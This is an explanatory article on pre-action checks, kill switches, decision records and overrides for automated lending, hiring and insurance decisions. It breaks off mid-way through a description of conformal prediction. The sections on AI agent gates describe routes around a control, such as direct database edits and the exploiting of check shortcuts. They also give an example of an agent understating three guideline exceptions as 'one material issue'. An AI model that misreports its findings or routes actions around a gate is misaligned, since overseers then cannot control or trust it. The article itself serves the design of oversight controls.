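# Automated pre-action checks and kill switches for consequential AI decisions

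## Consequential decisions and the four controls placed around them

Employers, lenders, insurers and landlords use software to choose whom to interview, whom to lend to and what terms to offer. An automated pre-action check tests a decision after the software proposes it and before it takes effect. A kill switch halts the whole system or a defined part of it. The other two controls are a stored record of each decision and a person's power to reverse it. Regulators first made pre-action checks compulsory in automated trading, and whether decisions about people need the same requirement is still disputed.

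### One application, from data to lost loan

Suppose someone applies online for an $8,000 loan to replace a car. The lender's software collects the application form and a report from a credit bureau, a company that gathers people's borrowing histories. A statistical model turns these data into a score, an estimated 84% chance that the applicant will repay. A rule compares the score with the lender's minimum of 87%, and the software proposes a refusal. Another program writes the refusal letter and sends it. The applicant goes without the car or borrows elsewhere at a higher rate.

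The 84% is a prediction, an estimate of something the lender does not yet know. On its own it changes nothing. Scantamburlo, Baumann and Heitz (2023), in *On Prediction-Modelers and Decision-Makers*, argue that a prediction affects a person only through a rule for using it, and they derive that rule for a bank that wants to maximise its profit. Let p be the probability of repayment, α the profit if the customer repays, β the loss if the customer defaults, and γ the profit from putting the money to some other use. Lending earns pα − (1 − p)β on average, so the bank should lend when that is more than γ, which means when

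p > (β + γ) / (α + β).

With α at $1,000, β at $5,000 and γ at $200, the minimum is 5,200/6,000, or about 87%, and the lender refuses the applicant. If the lender charges more interest, so that α rises to $1,500, the minimum falls to 80% and the same applicant gets the loan (assuming the higher interest doesn't make the loan harder to repay). The decision, meaning the choice of one option over another, changes even though the prediction stays the same.

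There is often a step between score and decision in which people are sorted into categories such as "high risk". Raji, Liu and colleagues (2026) call this step assessment in *Bridging Predictions and Interventions*. Credit card lenders do it with a cut-off score, below which they do not lend. Some also set a band of scores within which a person reviews the application, according to the FDIC's *Scoring and Modeling*, a March 2007 chapter in a manual for US bank examiners. The software puts applicants in this band into a category before anyone has decided whether to lend to them.

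Whether a score amounts to a decision can also depend on who receives it. Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023) discusses a German applicant whom a lender rejected because of a score from the credit agency SCHUFA. The EU's highest court treated the score itself as the decision because the lender relied on it so heavily. Another lender might use the same number as one factor among several. Determining whether a model's output is a decision therefore requires checking how the recipient uses it.

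The next step is the action, which here is sending the letter. Until the software sends it, the lender can discard the refusal and the applicant will never know of it. The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, the US consumer finance regulator's commentary on its credit rules, likewise dates a written notice from when the lender mails or delivers it. An approval may need no letter, because handing over the money is notice enough. A pre-action check is possible only because there is a gap between proposal and action, though in software that gap may last a few milliseconds. The software enforces the check at the gate, the point through which a proposed action must pass to take effect.

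An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task by choosing and taking a series of actions through software tools, so it can take many actions before reaching one decision. Given the same loan application, an agent might order the credit report, email the applicant for a payslip and edit the customer file. Each of these actions has an effect before anyone has approved or refused the loan.

### Which decisions count

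A consequential decision materially affects a person's access to work, credit, housing, insurance, care or a similar good, or the terms on which they get it. Refusing a loan is a clear example. Setting a loan's interest rate or cutting a credit limit also counts, because the terms of credit can also prevent a person from using it.

In hiring, the term covers more than explicit rejections. If software ranks 400 applicants and the recruiter reads only the top 20, the ranking eliminates the other 380, even though the software doesn't label them as rejected. The term normally excludes scheduling interviews and forwarding applications to the right office.

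Whether a pricing decision counts as consequential depends on what is being sold. A personal quote for car insurance counts, and so does the rent that a landlord's software sets for a particular tenant. A personalised discount on coffee does not, however sophisticated the model. Much also depends on the word "materially", because a premium two dollars higher than a neighbour's affects a driver far less than one the driver cannot afford.

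Advertising is harder to classify, since a person who never sees a job advertisement is unlikely to apply. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) excludes advertising and routine scheduling.

### Four controls, in the order in which they act

A lender's system might decide 10,000 applications in a ten-hour day, which is 1,000 an hour, or one every 3.6 seconds. If loan officers spent five minutes on each, the lender would need more than 80 of them working without a break. If the company that supplies income data started sending monthly figures instead of yearly ones at 11:00 one morning, an applicant who earns $60,000 a year would appear to earn $5,000. The model would score applicants on the wrong income, and the system would start wrongly refusing some of them.

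A pre-action check could compare the supplied income with the income on the application form and hold any case where they differ widely. It is the only one of the four controls that can test every case before anyone is affected. But it tests only what its designers thought to test, so if nobody included the income comparison, the refusals would go through.

The decision record stores the inputs to one decision, the versions of the model and the rules, the results of the checks, the outcome and any human intervention. It contains more than an ordinary loan file. The FDIC's *Underwriting and Loan Approval Process* (2007) lists the usual contents of such a file as the signed application, the borrower's verified identity and evidence of financial capacity, such as a credit report. An investigator might notice a strangely low income in those papers, but could not tell which version of the model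 had run or whether any check had. The record does not stop a decision, but it lets an investigator find, weeks later, every applicant whom the lender refused because a monthly income was mistaken for an annual one, including the many who never complained.

Human override is a person's power to change or reverse a particular decision, before or after it takes effect. For example, a loan officer might approve a refused application after the applicant calls and provides a payslip. Only an override can bring in a fact that was never in the data. The Open Risk Manual, an online reference work, uses "low-side override" for accepting a risk that the system rejected and "high-side override" for rejecting one that it accepted. But overrides work one case at a time, and somebody has to notice the case first. Reviewers are also prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's output without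 enough scrutiny. The FDIC considers a high volume of overrides equivalent to having no cut-off score.

Suppose staff recognise the pattern at 11:40, after the system has decided about 670 applications. A kill switch stops it from deciding any more. Staff can use the switch before they understand what has gone wrong, so it is the one control suited to a fault that nobody foresaw. They could halt all decisions, only refusals, or only applications that rely on the faulty supplier. Any of these halts would also stop some sound decisions, and the lender would need a fallback process to handle cases while the system is down, which is a serious demand at 1,000 applications an hour. The switch does not change the 670 decisions already made. For those, staff have to search the records for the people affected and then use overrides to correct their cases.

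### Testing and audits

Lenders already examine their models in other ways, through work that bankers call validation. The FDIC divides validation into a review of the model's design, ongoing monitoring of its use, and a comparison of its forecasts with what borrowers went on to do. None of these steps checks a proposed refusal before the lender sends the letter.

Testing before release shows how one version of a system behaves on the data the testers had. The lender's model could pass every such test in January and still produce the refusals described above in March, because the incoming data had changed. A periodic audit examines decisions that have already taken effect, often only a sample, so its findings arrive after the letters have gone out. Comparing decisions with outcomes takes even longer. FICO scores, the best-known American credit scores, rank people by how likely they are to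 fall seriously behind on their debts within 24 months, so a lender has to wait about that long to see the full outcomes.

A pre-action check also cannot replace testing and audits, because it examines one application at a time. Finding out whether the model predicts well, or whether it turns down one group of people more often than another, requires looking at many decisions together.

### Blocks, errors and breakdowns

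When a check finds a problem, it can impose a hard block or a soft block, terms that the Prudential Regulation Authority, a bank regulator, used in its *Final Notice* (2024) on a London trading firm. A hard block stops the action, and the person proposing the action cannot override the block. A soft block is a warning that the same person can override. The lender might put a hard block on any approval above its maximum loan size, and a soft block on an application whose address differs from the one at the credit bureau.

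A block is hard if the person or system that proposed the action cannot override it alone. It need not stop the action permanently. *Health Information Technology in Healthcare Quality and Patient Safety* describes "hard-stops" in hospital software that let a clinician continue only after a significant step, such as consulting a pharmacist.

Checks make two kinds of mistake. They can flag or block a sound decision (a false alarm) or let a faulty one through (a miss). Suppose 100 of the day's 10,000 decisions are faulty. A check that flags 80 of them, and also flags 2% of the 9,900 sound ones, produces 20 misses and 198 false alarms. Staff then have 278 cases to review, and about seven in ten are sound. A stricter check usually produces fewer misses but more false alarms.

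These counts assume that somebody can tell a faulty decision from a sound one, which is harder than it looks. A loan may have been sound when it was made, even if the borrower later loses a job and defaults. Scantamburlo and colleagues point out that a prediction can be scored against what happened, but a decision has no such "ground truth". When a lender refuses a loan, it also never learns whether the applicant would have repaid it, a gap that Raji and colleagues discuss as "selective labels". In practice, the lender therefore has to settle in advance what counts as a fault, for instance wrong data, an outdated rule or a breach of its own policy or the law.

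The check can also break down. A check fails closed if actions are blocked while it is down, and fails open if they are allowed. The lender receives 250 applications in 15 minutes. If its check fails closed for that long, none of those applicants gets an answer, favourable or unfavourable, until the check is back. (Blocking a refusal only keeps the letter from going out and does not grant the loan.) If the check fails open, all 250 get unchecked answers.

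Which is better depends largely on whether the lender could undo the action. A lender that refuses a loan can send a corrected offer the next morning, but by then the applicant may have signed with a more expensive lender. Paying out a loan is even harder to undo once the borrower has spent the money. An employer can apologise to a candidate whom its software wrongly rejected, but cannot give the candidate a job that someone else has taken. Actions become harder to undo over time, and how hard depends at least as much on the person's circumstances as on the software. Where waiting does little harm and the action is hard to undo, there is good reason to fail closed. When an insurer is deciding whether to approve urgent treatment, however, the delay itself may harm the patient.

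### Whether to check every decision

The main argument for checking and recording every consequential decision is the speed at which automated systems make them. At 1,000 decisions an hour, a fault reaches hundreds of people before anyone notices, and no organisation could afford enough staff to read every case first. But each check brings false alarms and delay, and adds another component that can break. Full records require storing a great deal of personal data about people who may never question the outcome. Staff who know that a check exists may also look less carefully themselves.

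A day without blocks may mean that nothing was wrong or that the check tests for the wrong things, so the number of blocks does not show whether the check works. Raji and colleagues argue that an evaluation of a decision system should test whether it changes decisions and outcomes, not only whether it predicts accurately. The same standard suits the controls. The lender would compare periods or groups of applications with and without the check, and count the faulty refusals that reached applicants, the sound decisions that the check delayed, and the wrongly refused people who eventually got their loans. Before launch, the lender could also feed the check applications with planted faults, including the monthly-income error, and count how many it stops, though this would measure its performance only on faults that somebody had already thought of.

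## Where the check must sit to stop an action

Whether a check can stop an action depends on where it sits in the software and what other programs can do without it. If the lender's software can send the refusal letter without waiting for the result, the check may protect nobody, even if it recognises every planted fault.

### From proposal to action

Bhadane, Yerramsetti and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Control for AI Agents*, describe an insurer whose AI agent may approve payouts below $5,000 without senior review. The agent approves a claim for $4,800. The gate in their design has two parts, a controller that decides and a connector that acts, and the payment goes through them in five steps:

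1. The agent proposes the payment. The proposal is only a message, and it moves no money.
2. The controller receives the proposal and assembles its context. It rebuilds the state of the claim from a log of everything that has happened to it, such as damage estimates, documents and earlier approvals.
3. The check runs. Fixed rules test the proposal against the facts in the log, the policy in force, the authority of whoever approved it and the evidence the policy demands. They also take into account whether the insurer could reverse the payment.
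4. The controller records its reasons and returns an outcome.
5. If the outcome is "allow", the connector asks the controller once more whether the permission still holds, and then makes the payment.

Only the connector holds the passwords or digital keys that the payment system accepts, so an agent that ignored a refusal couldn't pay. If the agent held the keys, a fault could make it skip the check. The same reasoning applies to systems without an agent. A lender's scoring program has to read applications and return scores, but it doesn't need access to the mail server.

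Where the gate belongs also depends on when an action starts to affect someone. In the earlier hiring example, a check on the rejection emails would come too late for the 380 low-ranked applicants whom the recruiter never considers, so the gate has to sit between the ranking software and the recruiter's screen. For a personal insurance price, the check has to happen before the customer sees the quote.

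A gate that can only return "allow" or "deny" would return the same result for a claim that lacks an invoice as for one that the rules forbid. Bhadane and colleagues use seven outcomes. The examples below are illustrations.

| Outcome | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Allow | The connector carries out the action | The insurer pays the $4,800 |
| Monitor | The action goes ahead under observation, if the insurer can reverse it or compensate for it | The agent opens a repair booking that staff can cancel |
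| Ask for evidence | The gate holds the action and names the missing facts | The file has no repair invoice |
| Escalate | The gate holds the action for a person with enough authority | The amount is above the agent's limit |
| Pause | The gate holds the action until someone resolves a condition | Two versions of the payout rules might apply |
| Deny | The gate refuses the action | The rules let nobody pay this kind of claim |
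| Roll back | Staff or software reverse an action that has already happened, or compensate for it | The insurer recovers an overpayment |

When a proposal has several defects, the controller logs them all and returns the most restrictive outcome. It is also stricter about irreversible actions. If it is unclear whether an assessment follows from the recorded facts, a reversible action may be monitored, but an irreversible one goes to a person.

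### Complete mediation

The principle behind the gate comes from earlier work on computer security. The US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, and had to assume that one of them might be malicious. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) proposed a "reference monitor", which tests every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what the user may do. The mechanism that does the testing must be tamper-proof, run on every attempt, and be small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

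Anderson showed that Honeywell's GCOS III, a commercial system of the time, failed the last two requirements. Its hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory. But for some essential jobs, notably input and output, the program called on the operating system, most of which ran with that confinement suspended. The operating system could not qualify as the guard itself, because it and its supporting software ran to between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to test completely. Anderson concluded that any program exempt from the check becomes part of the security mechanism and has to meet the same standard.

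Three years later Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, listed "complete mediation" among eight design principles: "Every access to every object must be checked for authority." They applied it to start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance as well as normal running. They also advised scepticism towards proposals to save time by remembering the result of an earlier check, because the user's authority might have changed since.

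For the lender, the principle means that the gate must cover the main route from score to letter, the overnight job that re-sends failed emails, the tool staff use to correct files, and the script an engineer runs after an outage. Anderson's demand for a small mechanism is also a reason to keep large AI models out of the check. Bhadane and colleagues let models and people interpret documents first and store what they produce. Fixed rules then make the decision, so the same recorded inputs always give the same outcome.

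Running the check every time is not enough for loan decisions. The early security work dealt with whether a user had permission to open a file, which could be looked up on a list. A check on a loan refusal must also assess whether the refusal is sound.

### The market access rule

In 2010 US regulators required brokers to run pre-action checks. Investors generally reach a stock exchange through a broker, and their orders carry the broker's identifier. By 2010 some brokers let customers send orders under that identifier straight to the exchange, bypassing the broker's systems. Traders called this arrangement "naked" access when no checks applied. The broker was legally responsible for the trades but might not know about them.

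In the release that adopted its market access rule, the US stock market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC, 2010), worked through an example. A faulty program sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20. If staff take two minutes to notice, the program will have sent 120,000 orders worth $720 million. The SEC also had in mind the afternoon of 6 May 2010, when share prices fell by more than 5% within minutes and soon recovered.

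Rule 15c3-5 (Code of Federal Regulations, 2011) requires brokers to have controls "reasonably designed" to reject orders that would take a customer or the broker over a preset credit or capital limit. The controls must also be designed to reject orders that appear to be mistakes because their price or size is out of range or they duplicate another order. The broker chooses the limits. Only people and accounts that the broker has approved may use the trading systems. With narrow exceptions, the controls must be under the broker's "direct and exclusive control". Every year, the broker must review them and its chief executive must certify them.

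Several disputes over the draft were about where the check should sit. Some firms wanted the exchanges to run it, since an exchange could treat every order alike. The SEC welcomed exchange checks as an addition but kept the duty on the broker. One firm wanted brokers to measure their exposure by completed trades, because many orders are never filled. The SEC refused, since by the time a trade is complete the broker already owns the shares. Brokers have to count orders as they enter them, though they may discount for the likelihood that an order goes unfilled. Based on talks with the industry, the SEC estimated that the technology would cost an average of $51,000 per broker to set up and $47,300 a year to run.

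### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital was a New Jersey broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes the events of 1 August 2012 as part of a settlement in which Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings. Knight's router, a program named SMARS, split each customer's "parent" order into smaller "child" orders and sent them to the exchanges.

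That morning the New York Stock Exchange was starting a new programme for small investors' orders, and Knight had written new router code for it. The code was meant to replace an old function, Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but had left on its servers. It also reused the flag (a yes-or-no setting) that had once switched Power Peg on. Power Peg had counted the shares traded for each parent order and stopped when the order was full. In 2005 Knight moved the counting step elsewhere in the code without retesting Power Peg, which would no longer stop when an order was full.

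Knight began installing the new code on 27 July. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and no second technician reviewed the work. From about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that named the router and gave the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them before the market opened at 9:30.

Seven servers then handled the new orders correctly. On the eighth, the flag started Power Peg, which sent child orders without end. From 212 parent orders, the router produced more than 4 million executions in about 45 minutes, roughly 1,500 a second. Knight ended up holding about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares short. It lost more than $460 million, or about $10 million a minute. Other investors were also affected, as the prices of 37 stocks moved by more than 10% while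 Knight's trades made up over half of the volume.

Knight had pre-action checks for erroneous orders in its customer interface, its order management system and its system for filling orders internally. All of them came before the router, and the 212 orders were sound when they passed. The fault arose inside the router, and Knight had no adequate check on what the router sent to the market. The SEC gave the example of a control that compares the orders leaving the router with those that entered it. If a customer wanted 500 shares and the router had already bought 500, such a control could have blocked the next order. Another part of Knight's system had registered that the parent orders had been filled, but it did not pass this on to the router. Knight also had a price limit, but it did not apply to these orders because they were for the opening auction and had arrived before the market opened.

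A second control failed because Knight had not linked it to the sending of orders. This was a $2 million position limit on the internal account where the unwanted trades collected. At that morning's average pace, the account would have passed the limit in about a second, but no software stopped the router when it did. Knight relied on people watching a screen that showed positions only after the trades, did not display the limits, sent no alerts and fell behind when volumes were high. Senior staff saw the positions growing at the opening but could not quickly tell where they came from, because the account pooled trades from several sources.

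The technology team then looked for the fault while the router was still connected to the market. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. Those servers still had Power Peg on them, so incoming orders now activated it there too and the problem got worse. Knight had given its staff no clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system.

The market access rule had been in force for about a year by then, and Knight's compliance department had concluded that the firm met it. Staff had mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that each worked as intended, without considering what would happen if the router malfunctioned. In October 2011, a trading desk had used leftover test data to quote live prices and lost nearly $7.5 million, but Knight fixed only the system concerned and did not carry out a wider review. The SEC (2013) fined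 Knight $12 million in its first case under the rule.

The case is strong evidence that a check's position matters, since a simple comparison at the last step before the market could have caught an error that three earlier sets of checks could not. It is weaker evidence of how often such final checks prevent losses, because stopping a faulty order rarely leads to a public investigation.

### When a valid approval goes stale

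A decision can pass a check and become wrong before it takes effect. In the insurance example, the agent approves the $4,800 claim, as its rules allow. Before the insurer pays, a revised estimate raises the loss to $7,200, which requires senior approval. The original approval is genuine and nobody has withdrawn it, but it is no longer sufficient for the claim. Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem.

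The simplest remedy is an expiry time, which *Execution-Time Validation of Context-Carrying Action Intents in Industrial Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) uses alongside other conditions. An expiry time alone is crude, because a ten-minute limit would let the insurer pay on an estimate that changed after two minutes and would reject an unchanged claim after eleven. Bhadane and colleagues tie each approval to the facts and rules it relied on. If any of them changes, the approval lapses and the controller decides again. The approval stays lapsed even if the estimate later returns to $4,800, because the log still contains the change.

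A gate that rechecks an action just before it runs must also check whether the data has changed since the agent read it. *Consumer-Time Validity in Stateful AI Runtimes* (2026) demonstrates this in a live test with AI agents. One session read a file and asked for approval to change it. A second session got its own approval and saved a newer version. When the first approval came through, the software rechecked the actor, the file, the type of operation and the version of the permissions. All of these matched, and the first session overwrote the newer file because the software never compared the file's current version with the one that session had read. Even with a version check, another change can arrive between the check and the write unless both happen in a single indivisible, or "atomic", operation.

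*From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* (2026) lists what a gate should recheck in that step, including the case, the policy, the approver's authority, the scope of the approval and whether someone has already used it. But checking these items one by one can also fail, as *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (2026) shows. Suppose a live approval refers to version 7 of a record, and a revoked one refers to the current version, 8. A request that combines the live approval with the current version number passes each test, although neither approval permits the action. The gate has to confirm that all the items belong to the same approval.

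Bhadane and colleagues tested their design on 42 hand-written cases, of which 27 contained a failure and 15 were clean. Each case was a sequence of facts, documents, approvals and proposals, with a stated correct outcome. Software replayed each sequence in order, without a live AI agent. The researchers compared their gate with one that checked each proposal only once.

| Measure | Checked once | Rechecked before acting |
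|---|---|---|
| Later-invalidated approvals identified | 0 of 15 | 15 of 15 |
| Actions that took effect but should not have | 15 of 23 | 1 of 23 |
| Clean cases held unnecessarily | 0 of 15 | 1 of 15 |
| Actions sent to a person | 5 of 43 | 14 of 43 |

The one harmful action that got past the rechecking gate was valid when it was sent, but the facts changed before the outside system completed it, and the insurer's side could only compensate afterwards. The gate held one clean case, in which the amount had changed but stayed within the same approval limit, so the second decision repeated the first. The study also tested a cruder gate that cancelled an approval after any change to the file. In five extra scripts full of irrelevant events, this gate forced 74 repeat decisions and cancelled five approvals needlessly, while the selective gate did neither.

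The zero in the first row was certain because the authors built the comparison gate so that it could not recheck. They acknowledge this, and add that an ordinary check of current policy just before the action could catch many of the same changes. They wrote the rules and the cases themselves, and did not measure delay or performance in a working business. Two of the four authors have email addresses at RunCtrl, a vendor in this field, so they have a commercial interest in the result. The replay shows that the design meets its specification. The number of cases sent to people nearly tripled, which suggests the design could add substantially to their workload, though the actual rate would depend on how often facts change between approval and action.

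### Ways around the gate

A gate can stop only the actions that pass through it. Bhadane and colleagues use the term "governance bypass" for an action that takes another route, such as a direct edit to a database, and say their design cannot prevent it. Naked access was a similar bypass. To close such routes, engineers have to list every way in which a record can change or money can move, then remove the credentials from everything except the gate. They may have to keep emergency access, with each use logged. Every night, the lender could also compare the mail server's list of letters with the gate's records to find letters that have no matching record and so bypassed the gate.

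An agent can also get a faulty action through the gate by supplying the facts the check relies on. In another example from Bhadane and colleagues, software reads an application to insure commercial property worth $8.2 million and finds three exceptions to the insurer's guidelines. The agent summarises them as "one material issue" and recommends cover, and a junior underwriter relies on the summary and approves. If the file kept only the summary, no later check could find the other exceptions. Their design therefore stores the extracted facts separately from the agent's statements about them, so that the controller can detect the contradiction. The design still depends on the stored facts being correct. If the software misreads the amount of a loss, the gate will make the same wrong decision every time, and if the revised estimate is in an unread email, the gate will allow the payment.

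An automated check cannot hold or record a refusal that never passes through software, such as when a loan officer tells a caller not to bother applying.

### Breakdowns and delay

Whether a gate fails open or closed depends partly on how it gives permission. Saltzer and Schroeder recommended refusing access by default and granting it only with explicit permission. If the connector acts only when it receives an "allow", a controller crash stops everything, and staff notice quickly because no letters go out. If it acts unless it receives a "deny", the same crash lets everything through, and staff see nothing unusual. Refusal can also be unsafe, so an organisation that wants some actions to continue during a breakdown has to list them in advance.

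A check can also fail while it is still running. Knight's monitoring screen gave inaccurate figures when trading was heaviest, and the firm could not test whether its systems were relying on old data. A gate can guard against this by treating data older than a set age as a failure.

The connector may also send a payment and get no reply. The payment may or may not have gone through, so a second attempt might pay the customer twice. Bhadane and colleagues attach a unique key to each payment, which lets a payment system that supports such keys detect a repeat. With simpler systems, staff discover the duplicate only when they reconcile the accounts.

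The delay that a gate adds depends mostly on what it checks and where the check runs. Most available measurements come from gates for AI agents. In *aiAuthZ* (2026), a decision under fixed rules took between 0.006 and 0.030 milliseconds, including two encrypted database writes. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) reports less than 0.01 milliseconds. *Before the Tool Call* (2026) measured a median of 53 milliseconds over 1,000 requests for a check by a cloud service, excluding network travel time. The same check on a local machine took 174 milliseconds because each request started a separate program. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) says that checks that have to reason about context may need tens to hundreds of milliseconds.

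These delays would not matter to a lender that decides one application every 3.6 seconds. For an agent that makes 100 tool calls in a single task, the cloud check would add about five seconds and the local one 17. A trading program that sends 1,000 orders a second could not use either, because even the faster cloud check takes 53 milliseconds and, handling one order at a time, can check only about 19 a second.

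Engineers can save time by skipping the check for minor actions, reusing earlier results or checking actions in batches. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* warns that an attacker can exploit each of these shortcuts, and reusing results also brings back the problem of stale approvals. It suggests a fast route for familiar, low-risk actions and a slow one for the rest. An attacker could then target the rule that sorts actions between the two by flooding the slow route with borderline cases.

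For decisions about people, the longest delay usually comes from check outcomes that require human review. A reviewer who takes ten minutes over a case adds more than ten thousand times the delay of the cloud check, and an applicant whose case arrives on a Friday evening may wait until Monday.

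## What a check can test on a single decision

Even a well-placed gate stops only the faults its check can detect. For a single decision, the check can test the data, compliance with the organisation's rules, the size of the action, how familiar the case is, how certain the model is, and the reason given for the outcome.

### Missing and implausible data

The simplest test checks the fields the model is about to use and lists any that are missing or implausible. A missing value does the most harm when software fills the gap without flagging it. If a credit report has no figure for existing debts and the program stores a zero, the applicant appears to owe nothing.

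A range check rejects values outside set bounds. Now I Know's *The Making of a Million-Dollar Fly* quotes Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, recalling that early customers could order a negative quantity of books and receive a credit on their cards. A minimum quantity of one would have prevented that. A range check would not catch the monthly-income error described earlier, because some people do earn $5,000 a year. Comparing the income with the application form would catch it, and the ratio of exactly twelve to one would suggest the cause.

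A check will pass data that are wrong but plausible. If a credit bureau has merged the files of two people with the same name, every field may still be complete, within range and consistent with the rest. Comparing data from two sources helps only if the sources are independent. If the income supplier copied its figure from the application form, the two figures will match even if they are wrong.

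### Fixed rules

A rule check takes facts about the case and returns either a pass or a fail with the rule that the case broke. A lender can require borrowers to be at least 18, and a haulage company can require its drivers to hold a valid licence. A rule can also confirm that the model did not receive a prohibited input, such as the applicant's religion, though this does not stop the model from using a close substitute. Rules run quickly, and staff can read them and see why a case failed.

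The facts are less certain when software has to extract them from text. *Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) tested this with four large language models (LLMs), AI systems that read and write text, on 210 generated résumés for 14 jobs. Some résumés had required qualifications removed, and others had preferred ones added. When the LLMs marked each qualification as present, absent or unclear, they detected between 26% and 87% of the removals, depending on the model. A rule that rejects anyone without a required skill would depend on those marks.

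Asking for a plain verdict was no safer. When the researchers removed three required qualifications from résumés for a software engineering job, one model's average score fell from 72 to 59.5 out of 100, but it still shortlisted the candidate every time. The résumés were synthetic and tidy, so these rates may not hold for real applications.

### Limits on amounts and changes

A limit check compares the proposed amount, and often earlier amounts, with a ceiling, a floor or a maximum change. It needs no information about how the program arrived at the amount, so it can stop faults that nobody foresaw.

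*Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies* (Eisen, 2011) describes how a researcher in Eisen's biology laboratory tried to buy *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print textbook from 1992. Amazon listed 15 used copies from $35.54 and two new ones, the cheaper at $1,730,045.91.

Eisen followed the two new copies and worked out how their sellers set prices. Once a day, a seller named profnath set its price at 0.9983 times that of its rival, bordeebook, to be slightly cheaper. Some hours later, bordeebook set its own price at 1.270589 times profnath's. Eisen suspected that bordeebook had no copy and would have had to buy profnath's to fill an order, which would explain the markup. Either rule could work well against a seller with a stable price. Together, they multiplied the price in each round by

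0.9983 × 1.270589 ≈ 1.2684,

a rise of about 27%. After n rounds the price is 1.2684ⁿ times its starting value, so it grows tenfold in ln 10 / ln 1.2684 ≈ 9.7 rounds. The figures in Eisen's post fit this formula. He saw bordeebook's price at $3,536,675.57, and eight more rounds bring it to about $23.7 million, in line with the peak of $23,698,655.93 on 18 April. The next day profnath's price dropped to $106.23, and bordeebook's soon followed, to $134.97. If the spiral had started from that level, it would have needed about 51 daily rounds to reach the peak, so the fault may have run for some seven weeks.

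A simple price ceiling of $500 would have stopped the escalation by blocking the sixth rise from the starting price of $134.97. Only one of the two sellers would have needed the ceiling, because the other's program would then have settled at a nearby price.

A limit on price increases would have worked only if the seller had chosen it well. A rule against any single increase above 30% would have blocked nothing, since each was about 27%. A rule against rising more than 50% in a week would have blocked the second increase, which brought the total to 61%. Comparing the price with the competitor's would also have failed, because bordeebook's price was always 1.27 times a genuine competing offer. The check has to use a price that neither program influences, such as that of the used copies at $35.54.

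A limit on amounts can't catch an error that stays within the limit, and it can't check a refusal, which has no amount. For example, if a fault doubles a car insurance quote from $900 to $1,800, a $5,000 ceiling won't block it.

### Cases unlike the training data

A model learns from past cases, and its estimates are least reliable for people who resemble none of them. Out-of-distribution detection compares one person's data with the training data and returns a measure of how unusual that person is. One such measure is the Mahalanobis distance, D, which takes into account that some features rise and fall together:

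D² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ).

The distance is calculated from the applicant's values (x), the averages in the training data (μ), and a table of how much each feature varies and how closely each pair moves together (Σ). Suppose income and monthly rent have a correlation of 0.8. An applicant two standard deviations above average on both has a distance of about 2.1. An applicant whose income is two standard deviations above average and whose rent is two below has a distance of about 6.3, even though neither figure is unusual alone. A lender could hold every case with a distance above 4.

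Much of the research on this problem used images, and the methods transfer poorly to tables of applicants, which have no equivalent of the constant features a detector can rely on in images. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) points out, for example, that a dog looks like a dog in any collection of photographs.

A model's own confidence is a poor test of whether a case is unlike its training data. If a model has learned that higher incomes mean lower risk, it may give a near-certain score to someone whose income is ten times higher than any in that data. *CCD* (2026), a paper on detecting unusual cases in tables, cites a medical study whose title includes the statement that uncertainty estimation "Does Not Enable Reliable OOD [out-of-distribution] Detection".

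A system can also make the wrong decision on a case that resembles past cases. If an applicant's monthly income is entered as annual income, the applicant may look like an ordinary student. After layoffs in one industry, its workers may submit the same kinds of applications as before but repay loans less often.

### Uncertainty and abstention

A check can hold a case when the model's confidence in its prediction is too low. Researchers call this selective prediction, and *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) traces it to a 1970 paper by Chow. In the usual formulation, set out in *Leveraging Data to Say No* (2026), the system releases a prediction only if its confidence reaches a threshold τ. Otherwise it abstains, and the case goes to a person or a stronger model, or waits for more data.

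Coverage is the share of cases the system decides, and selective risk is the error rate among those cases. If the lender's system decides 8,000 of 10,000 applications and gets 400 of them wrong, its coverage is 80% and its selective risk is 5%. Raising the threshold τ usually lowers both coverage and selective risk.

The best threshold depends on what errors and reviews cost. In the earlier lending example, an approved borrower who defaults costs the lender $5,200, including the $200 it could have earned elsewhere. Refusing someone who would have repaid costs the lender $800. If p is the probability of repayment, the expected loss is 5,200(1 − p) from approving and 800p from refusing. If a review costs $100 and always gives the right answer, it is worth paying for when both expected losses are above $100, which is when p is between 12.5% and about 98%.

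That covers nearly every applicant because of the unrealistic assumption that the reviewer can foresee who will repay, which no loan officer can do. A review is worthwhile only if the reviewer knows or can find out something the model does not have. Abstention also affects people unevenly, since applicants from groups with little credit data more often receive uncertain predictions, as *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) notes.

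Developers can set the threshold on a finished model or train the model to abstain. For LLMs, *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) found that the apparent advantage of such training came largely from better answers and much less from better decisions about when to abstain. An organisation that buys its model may therefore lose little by adding only a threshold.

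### Split conformal prediction

A threshold on confidence works only as well as the confidence figures, and many models are overconfident. Conformal prediction, which *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* (2026) credits to Vladimir Vovk and collaborators in the 1990s, replaces the single prediction with a set of possible outcomes that contains the true one at a chosen rate. The "split" version has four steps:

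1. The lender sets aside n = 999 past loans with known outcomes that the model did not train on. These are the calibration cases.
2. It gives each loan a score, which is 1 minus the probability that the model gave to what actually happened. If the model estimated a 90% chance of repayment, the loan scores 0.10 if the borrower repaid and 0.90 if the borrower defaulted.
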